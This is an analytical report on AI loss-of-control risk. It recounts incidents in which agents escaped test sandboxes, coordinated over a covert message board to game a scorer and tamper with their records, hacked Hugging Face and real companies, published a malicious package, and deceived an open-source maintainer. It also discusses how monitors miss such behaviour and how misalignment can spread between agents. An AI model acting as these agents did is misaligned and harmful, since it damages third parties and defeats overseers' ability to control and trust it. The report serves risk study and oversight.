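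Agents would also need a reason to use this ability. On whether they would have one, Cotra points to how quickly their behaviour had changed. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or found an answer file. In July, about 700 agents worked together on the attack, some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained commands disguised as other commands. Compared with the earlier cases, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size could produce agents that try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going.

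Cotra also doubts that people will get another warning this clear. The July agents made little effort to hide from humans, though they could easily have done so. Future groups of agents may hide their activity better, and companies may play down what they find.

Writing for the research group Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) is less surprised. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. This only partly answers Cotra, who was mainly surprised by the scale of the cooperation and by the agents' aims, which hacking benchmarks do not measure.

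The later steps are more doubtful because they require long-term strategy in situations where nobody can check the answer, and agents are still weak at this. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November tests, Newsroom America reports. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), he and Arvind Narayanan seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the summer's incidents as a crisis for alignment.

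A long sequence can also fail at any point. Suppose five steps remain after the initial deployment. If each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. At 80% per step, it is about 33%. Nobody has good evidence for either per-step figure. The later steps could be easier than the early ones, since a group of agents that already controls the monitoring is less likely to be caught by it.

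In September, Cotra described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and wrote that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even over a period of months (Cotra). She does not present her six-month forecast as a measurement. By early December, more than half of the six months had passed without a publicly known case of a lasting rogue deployment. This gives little reassurance, because the forecast concerns what agents will be able to do, and nobody would know about a deployment that had stayed hidden.

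### Misalignment that spreads between agents

Developers usually test a model's aims before they deploy it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these tests could miss the most plausible near-term way for a model to turn consistently against its developer. Most copies of the model might start out with harmless aims, but a few might adopt harmful ones during deployment, perhaps when an ambitious task gives them far more resources than any test did, and pass these aims on to other copies.

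Even thorough testing can miss a rare change of this kind. Suppose it happens once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If its agents then carry out ten million tasks, it will happen about 100 times.

The amount of harm depends on how well the new aims spread. If each affected copy passes them to an average of 0.5 others, each original case leads to two affected copies in total, counting itself. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. If the average is above one, the number can keep growing until someone intervenes or no unaffected copies remain.

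The aims could spread through anything that many copies read. An agent might leave traces of them in shared code, intentionally or not, and other agents that work on the code might pick them up. They could also spread through the internet. Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a while often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. An agent could also spread its aims deliberately by starting an internal rogue deployment and using it to alter the instructions or memory files that other copies receive, or to tamper with the inference servers. A single misaligned copy could then affect many others, even if the model's weights never changed.

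Long-term aims are more likely to spread, because an agent that has one gains helpers by passing it on. An aim that appears during deployment also bypasses most of the developer's training and testing, so Redwood Research thinks models could become dangerous in this way before they are capable enough to hide bad aims throughout training. It still considered this quite unlikely for the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

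The July attack provides partial support. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found ways to exchange messages, and used the messages to share ways of cheating and recruit helpers. This shows that behaviour can spread between agents through a channel their developer did not intend, but not that a lasting aim can spread the same way, since the agents already shared an interest in passing their tests.

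Few companies had addressed the problem when Redwood Research reviewed their safety documents. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed it, but the corresponding documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic was not worried, mainly because it judged that Mythos lacked the care and strategic skill to spread misalignment without someone noticing quickly. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected that limitation to disappear soon.

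A developer could also argue that because its earlier models never tried to spread misalignment, a slightly more capable one probably won't either. Redwood Research finds this argument somewhat reasonable if the new model does similar work, but less so the more capable the new model is than its predecessors. The earlier models' behavior is also weak evidence if agents rarely try to spread misalignment without a good opportunity.

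AI companies generally use their own models to watch their agents, so misalignment would be especially hard to catch if it spread to the monitors. A company can test for this by showing the monitor staged examples of misbehaviour and checking whether it reports them. According to Wiblin, companies were not doing this at scale in May 2026, because most did not yet think collusion between agents and monitors was a problem.

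## Containment failures in 2026 and why they recur

Containment failures have a much fuller public record than the other pathways. In the first seven months of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during tests, and an agent in a UK government test tried to trick strangers online. OpenAI's case is the largest and best documented, and early signs of it appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

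### From a missing file to a message board

On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to complete the task and tried to reach the internet through the server that supplied its software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note on the same server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

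Other agents found notes like this the next day and wrote their own, turning the server into a message board. OpenAI says they could do this without hacking because the company had given its agents a shared login. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, partly with tips from the board. An internal team saw some of this around that time, but agents kept using the board.

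On June 26, agents made themselves administrators of the server. The staff who investigated an alert the next day let the test continue. They worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or see why it mattered when the agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. Their teams found an unauthorised user account, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw that had allowed the break-in and let cyber tests resume on July 7.

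Just after midnight UTC, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the main model in the tests had trained while the old message board was running, and its agents set up a new board later that day.

### Why 700 agents joined the attack

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the break-in worked. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

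Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that another AI model would check their records to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days trying to fool this checker, although OpenAI had not set one up. Their plans included swapping the target programs for easier ones, interfering with the scoring and tampering with the records of their own actions.

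One agent became the main organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tests. Some of the agents that agreed crashed, and the rest of the group learned from the results.

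The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues about the scoring. On July 10, an agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return its own files, and hundreds of others left their projects to join the attack. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's systems. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of those that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began.

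The two reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and concluded that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents, and the two aims were often hard to tell apart. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have deterred agents that wanted to understand the scorer.

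Few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). An agent that acknowledged the attack was out of scope then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

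### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a security alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in. On July 20, nine days after the first intrusion, OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

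OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is harder to show that this monitoring would catch the next attack, which may look different.

The outside investigation left out the events of July 19, and its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues believe they saw a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

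The more serious weakness is that people could not read most of the about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The investigators did not catch it in an outright lie but are not confident they would have noticed one. These problems hardly affect the number of messages, which anyone with the data can count, but they matter more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because that finding depends on the model's interpretation of the agents' motives.

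### Anthropic's change of mind

Two days after OpenAI made the attack public, Anthropic began looking for similar cases among its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents within a day. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a flag. It was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

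Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked it instead. It did this in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get that address, so it tried to find money to buy a number. When that failed, it found an email provider that did not require a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

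In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models arguably had good reason to think everything they met was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading. By then it had also found a fourth incident that the first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

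Anthropic changed its mind largely because of experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but it seldom did so in the middle of a plan. During the incident, it had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

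To test whether a mistaken belief had caused the attack, the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing.

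These experiments do not show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. The researchers found no sign that it was aware of being dishonest, although it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. But even a sincere belief that an action is harmless is a poor safeguard when the model adjusts that belief to suit its plan.

### Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

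In a broadly similar case, one of Meta's models hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which gives no further details. The article also mentions researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, so the public list of incidents may be incomplete.

UK AISI ran its test with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, mostly in one sustained effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

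In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that UK AISI regarded this as its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

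UK AISI points out that no agent escaped its sandbox, so this was not strictly a containment failure. It is still a useful comparison because Mythos 5 behaved much as it had in Anthropic's test, where the connection was open by accident.

| Case | How agents got online | What they targeted | Who noticed first | Time until the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unknown flaws in the package server | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | 9 days |
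| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Connection left open by mistake | A real company's database | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | Up to almost 4 months |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Same mistake | PyPI and a security company | PyPI's automatic checks, within about an hour | Up to almost 4 months |
| Anthropic: research model | Same mistake | One company's application | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | Up to almost 4 months |
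| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6, January | Same kind of mistake | Outside systems | Anthropic, in a later search | About 7 months |
| UK AISI, July | Access allowed | An open-source project and its maintainers | UK AISI's network monitoring | Up to 3 days |

UK AISI was quickest because its security team was watching the network. The team noticed data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic was slowest because it found its cases by rereading old records. Testers also cannot count on victims to alert them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

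### Why the failures recur

Agents learn in training that getting around obstacles earns rewards. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the hidden original and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine it was using, changed the time on it and also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

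OpenAI had trained that model to be especially persistent because long, difficult tasks require persistence. But a persistent agent will also keep working on tasks it can't do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

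The same pattern appears in several other cases. Two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets, and some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Testers can remove broken tasks once they find them, but very hard tasks are difficult to tell apart from impossible ones, and testers learn the most about the best models from the hardest tasks. Removing every broken task would still not prevent all misbehavior, because in some of AISI's runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

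With so many runs, even rare behaviour becomes likely. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out and 50,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. One success may be enough, because agents pass on what they find, which makes the next failure easier unless someone cleans up. The OpenAI agents that regained administrator access on July 19 did so with material that earlier agents had left behind. In UK AISI's test, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used.

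The number of runs also makes failures harder to find. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them.

Many of the set-up mistakes were simple. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether the exercises could reach the internet, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

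The margin for mistakes like these shrinks as agents become more capable. Anthropic's models got into their victims' systems with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, but OpenAI's agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server alone between June 26 and July 13.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description is hard to accept because, according to OpenAI's own timeline, all three had already occurred together in May.

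### Engineering mistakes or a problem with the agents?

The Next Web treats Anthropic's incidents as a supplier problem, because one contractor built all four exercises and the models acted on false information. This view has considerable support. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and instructions its customers get.

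A hundredfold drop still leaves some risk. If the July attack had shrunk in proportion, it would have involved seven agents instead of 700. In the actual attack, a single agent found both the leaked credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

Instructions can also lose their effect as an agent keeps working. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of trials if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then.

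Cotra thinks that efforts to harden test environments will ultimately fail. In early July, OpenAI closed one hole and agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting, which supports this view. Useful agents need a source of software and data, and they can attack that source.

Defenders can remove a weak point instead of repairing it, as OpenAI did when it took the package server out of its research environment. They can also have their own models search for security holes before a test begins, which OpenAI has started to do. But the search works only if those models are at least as good as the agents in the test, and the purpose of many tests is to find out how good a new model is.

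Hardening would therefore have prevented Anthropic's incidents and might only have delayed OpenAI's. It would not have changed what the agents would do once they were online, and many agents need to be online to be useful. Monitoring can catch some of what gets through, but Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

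There is some evidence that training can change the agents themselves. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which this time was true, so their figures may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training. The biased reasoning did not become more common during training runs, unlike the probing at OpenAI.

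### What the cases show about the other pathways

None of these agents appears to have spent months waiting for an opportunity. OpenAI's agents began using the Hugging Face credentials on the day they found them, though they did sometimes hold back for tactical reasons. On July 13, agents with a working attack on the package server waited for a signal from the others before using it. Another agent considered temporarily keeping a method to itself, in case a rush of agents using it led someone to fix the flaw. Agents can evidently choose to delay when it helps them, at least for a few hours and for the sake of a test score.

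The agents predicted events poorly, however. When their sandboxes began resetting without warning, some claimed to see a pattern and predicted when the next resets would come. One persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but the resets did not come when it expected. Wijk and colleagues describe such forecasts as overconfident, which fits the results of the coding studies.

There is little evidence that any agent wanted independence. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Mythos 5 looked for money only because it needed a phone number. UK AISI likewise thinks its agent deceived people to complete the exercise. OpenAI's agents are the hardest to classify because some put the group ahead of their own tests, though the group's main purpose was still to pass tests.

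No agent is known to have taken model weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents, and UK AISI's agents did not attack the institute's own systems. But Anthropic's exercises ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the models may not have been able to reach any weights. The lack of theft in Anthropic's incidents therefore reflects how it set up the tests more than what the models would have done with an opportunity.

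OpenAI's agents had more of an opportunity on the afternoon of July 19, when they read 956 secrets from the company's cloud, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. Those credentials would have been useful to an agent trying to set up a lasting internal rogue deployment. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in the test then took over parts of the testing system and, at 17:34, solved one of the exercises in the intended way. Staff began shutting the test down three minutes later.

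## Methods for weighing the pathways against one another

Analysts can count containment failures, but the other three pathways have few or no public cases. Comparing all four therefore also requires methods that work with little data. Analysts can split an escape into stages, work out how much a year without incidents should reassure them, or ask experts for forecasts.

### Base rates

A base rate is the number of times something has happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000.

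Three is a small count, and chance alone could have made it one or six. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under that model, the 95% interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per 141,006 runs. The rate could therefore be as low as one in 228,000 runs or as high as one in 16,000. At the central estimate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents, with a 95% interval of 4 to 62 for the average.

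That interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of what to count can matter just as much. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to one in 23,500, or about 43 per million. Counting runs is better for estimating how often an agent behaves this way, though counting incidents is better for estimating how many organisations such tests will harm.

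Neither count consists of independent events. The four Opus 4.7 runs shared a fictional target with a real company's name, and all six runs shared an internet connection that should have been closed. If The Next Web is right that a single supplier problem explains the whole series, there was only one event, and the interval widens to between one in 5.6 million and one in 25,000.

The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts left the total at four incidents, or one in 120 million, which is roughly 2,500 times lower than one in 47,000. But the wider search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of helper agents. Most of these probably gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so including them lowers the overall rate without reducing the risk in the other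 runs.

A rate per run also doesn't account for how long the runs lasted. Each of the seven runs in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If most of the other runs were shorter, the rate understates the danger of long runs, and developers keep giving agents longer tasks.

Test conditions can change the rate greatly. With internet access deliberately left on, AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, which is some 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. The rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates may not hold if the same test is repeated, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

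Both organisations warn against applying their figures elsewhere. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also says the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

If a search finds only half of the incidents, the true rate is twice the observed one. Anthropic's wider search offers a rough check on how many were missed, because it found the same four incidents. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way: if two surveys find mostly the same animals, there are probably few others. This works only if the surveys don't tend to miss the same animals. Both of Anthropic's searches used AI to read the transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents. An AI reader can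 be fooled; the monitor, for example, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. METR may find more, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The public count may also be far too low for the industry as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most of these may be trivial. But if, for illustration, there were 30,000 and one in a thousand was as serious as the published cases, that would add 30 incidents to a public list of about half a dozen.

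Cooperation between agents is the biggest problem for this method. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the company was running 50,000 at the time (an illustrative figure), 1.4% of them took part. A calculation that treats agents as independent would then predict about 650 to 750 attackers in a repeat of the test. But a real repeat could easily involve none, or thousands, because most of the 700 joined after one agent had found a way in. It therefore makes more sense to count tests than agents, and one attack in one test is consistent with an average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per test.

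Base rates can also set a ceiling on the rate of events that have never happened. When an event has not occurred in N independent opportunities, its rate is probably below 3/N. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found no theft of weights, but a transcript counts as an opportunity only if the agent could reach the weights. Counting every transcript would wrongly put the ceiling at one in 160 million. If one transcript in 100,000 involved such access, again an invented figure, there were only 4,810 opportunities and the ceiling is one in 1,600. If none did, the search provides no ceiling.

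### Event trees

Nuclear engineers use event trees to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. They list the stages that lead to the accident, estimate the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones have occurred, and multiply these probabilities.

A tree for self-exfiltration might have five stages: the agent tries to leave, reaches its weights, gets them out, finds hardware to run them on, and evades the search for it. With an illustrative 50% chance at each stage, the chance of completing all five is 3%. At 90% each, it is 59%, about nineteen times higher, although the inputs have less than doubled. Even raising each stage from 50% to 60%, a difference few experts could defend, increases the overall chance from 3% to 8%.

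This sensitivity matters less when we use trees to compare pathways. An internal rogue deployment might have three stages: the agent tries, starts an unmonitored job, and avoids notice. At 50% each, the chance of success is 12.5%, four times the figure for self-exfiltration. If an agent is equally willing to attempt either route, the first stage is the same in both trees and cancels out. The comparison then doesn't require an estimate of how many agents have aims that call for escape, which is the hardest number to estimate. It still depends on the later stages. With self-exfiltration held at 50% per stage, it would become the more likely route if the three internal stages averaged less than about 31%.

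Multiplying the average chance of passing each stage gives too low an answer when the stages share a cause. Suppose an agent must pass five stages, and the company's security is equally likely to be lax or strict. The agent passes each stage 90% of the time if security is lax and 10% of the time if it is strict. The average chance of passing each stage is then 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives about 3%. The true chance of passing all five is about 30%, because lax security makes every stage easier to pass.

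Analysts can correct this by estimating each stage on the assumption that the agent has passed the earlier ones. An agent that has passed the first stage is probably in a lax company, so its chance of passing the second is 82%, not 50%. Its chance is 89% at the third stage and about 90% at each of the last two. Multiplying these figures by the 50% chance at the first stage gives the correct 30%. Such estimates are hard to make because people have to imagine a company whose defences have already failed several times and ask what else must be wrong with it.

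Leaving out alternative routes also makes the total too low. Each stage in the 50% tree might have a second way through that also works half the time, independently of the first. The chance of passing each stage would then rise to 75%, and the total to 24%. Sometimes an alternative skips stages, as when an agent takes only its harness and notes. A tree for weight theft would omit that route, however carefully someone estimated each branch.

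The way people divide up a tree can also make its estimate misleading. If a forecaster splits one 80% stage into two and gives each part 80% because both seem fairly likely, the chance falls to 64% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Forecasters can always find another obstacle or route to add, depending on whether they doubt that an escape is possible or worry about one.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives estimates for two of the pathways side by side. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and concerns a fictional leading American company. In "partial subversion", which is close to an internal rogue deployment, an AI controls enough of the company's computers to run unmonitored work. In "full subversion", it controls a whole cluster, and people have to alter the hardware to shut it down.

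| Date in the scenario | Partial subversion | Full subversion | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 80% | 50% | 30% |

These are the chances that an attempt would succeed, so they correspond to the later stages of a tree. Multiplying each by the chance that an AI makes the attempt would give the chance of the event itself.

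Dean's figures put internal subversion well ahead of self-exfiltration at every date from April 2027 on, but the poll behind them shows almost no gap. Dean asked about ten people at a security workshop how good at hacking an AI would have to be to achieve each goal in a well-defended datacentre, measured by how long the hardest tasks it could manage would take a team of five experts. The answers came to 271 days for taking control of its own server and 303 days for copying itself out. Dean then lowered the chances to allow for very strict security around the weights. For a fictional Chinese company in December 2027, this adjustment cut the chance of self-exfiltration from 50% to 10%. The ordering therefore comes mainly from Dean's view of future security, much as Greenblatt's ranking depends on caps on outgoing data.

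One estimate can already be compared with evidence: Dean had put the probability of partial subversion at only 1% for the end of 2026. In May of that year, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, a finding that Wiblin describes as the first from a systematic study of the question. Whether Dean's estimate was too low depends on the definition of partial subversion. Dean's summary includes deployments that people simply do not know about, which fits METR's finding. But the fuller definition requires that people cannot regain control without switching off the computers, and the deployments METR thought plausible were much too fragile to meet that condition.

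### Learning from silence

Patient agents produce no incidents to count, and an event tree can't estimate the probability that they exist because it needs that probability as an input. Analysts can instead use Bayes' rule to work out how much a period without any serious attempt at permanent escape should change their estimates. For each possible kind of agent, they multiply its prior probability by the chance that it would have made no such attempt during that period, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

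Here is an illustration with invented inputs:

| Kind of agent | Chance beforehand | Chance of a year with no serious attempt | Chance after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and well calibrated | 20% | 95% | 25% |
| Misaligned and poorly calibrated | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Not misaligned | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The products are 0.19, 0.06 and 0.50. They add up to 0.75, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

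The quiet year is good news overall, since it lowers the chance that the agent is misaligned from 50% to 33%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from largely ruling out clumsy agents. The chance of a patient misaligned agent rises from 20% to 25%, because the remaining possibilities take a larger share. Among misaligned agents, the share that are patient rises from 40% to 76%.

Further quiet years add very little evidence. After a second one, the figures are 26%, 2% and 72%. From then on, the evidence from each quiet year comes almost entirely from the 5% chance that a patient agent would have acted, so it would take about 14 quiet years to halve the odds that the agent is patient rather than safe. Developers replace their models long before that, so people must gather at least some of the evidence again for each new model.

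The answer therefore depends mostly on the initial guess. Someone who assigns a 2% probability to a patient agent, 3% to a clumsy one and 95% to neither will still assign about 2% to the patient agent after a quiet year. Two people who disagreed at the start of the year about whether patient agents exist will disagree almost as much at the end, even if both reason correctly.

The calculation also assumes that people would notice any attempt. If they notice only half, a clumsy agent has a 60% chance of leaving an apparently quiet year, instead of 20%, and the probability of a clumsy agent falls only from 30% to 21%. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, a quiet year is weaker evidence against a clumsy agent than the original calculation suggests.

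It is also unclear whether 2026 was a quiet year, because the attack on Hugging Face might count as a serious attempt. In the table, an agent that is not misaligned never makes a serious attempt, so counting the attack as one would rule out that kind of agent and leave a 96% chance that the agent is misaligned and clumsy. That conclusion is far too strong, because the table has no row for agents that do harm only in pursuit of an assigned task. With such a row, the attack would mostly raise the probability of that kind of agent and provide little evidence about the patient ones.

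Stronger evidence has to come from situations in which a patient agent and a safe one would behave differently. A researcher could stage an apparent chance to escape. If a patient agent would try to escape 10% of the time and a safe one never would, passing 20 independent tests would cut the odds that an agent is patient by almost 90%, far more than a decade without an escape attempt would. But if a patient agent can recognise staged opportunities, it will decline all of them, and passing the tests will provide no evidence that an agent is safe.

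### Expert forecasts

Experts can consider evidence that does not fit into any of these calculations. But the large surveys have no separate questions about the four pathways, so we have to rely on answers to related questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters put the chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031 at one in four. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

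These forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Few were thinking mainly of escaped agents, so the 16% covers much more than loss of control.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. That is already a poor description of agents that finish a week of expert work, so the rapid-progress figures are probably more relevant.

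For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts included staff of banks and AI safety institutes, professors, and government policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers classed harm as "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy.

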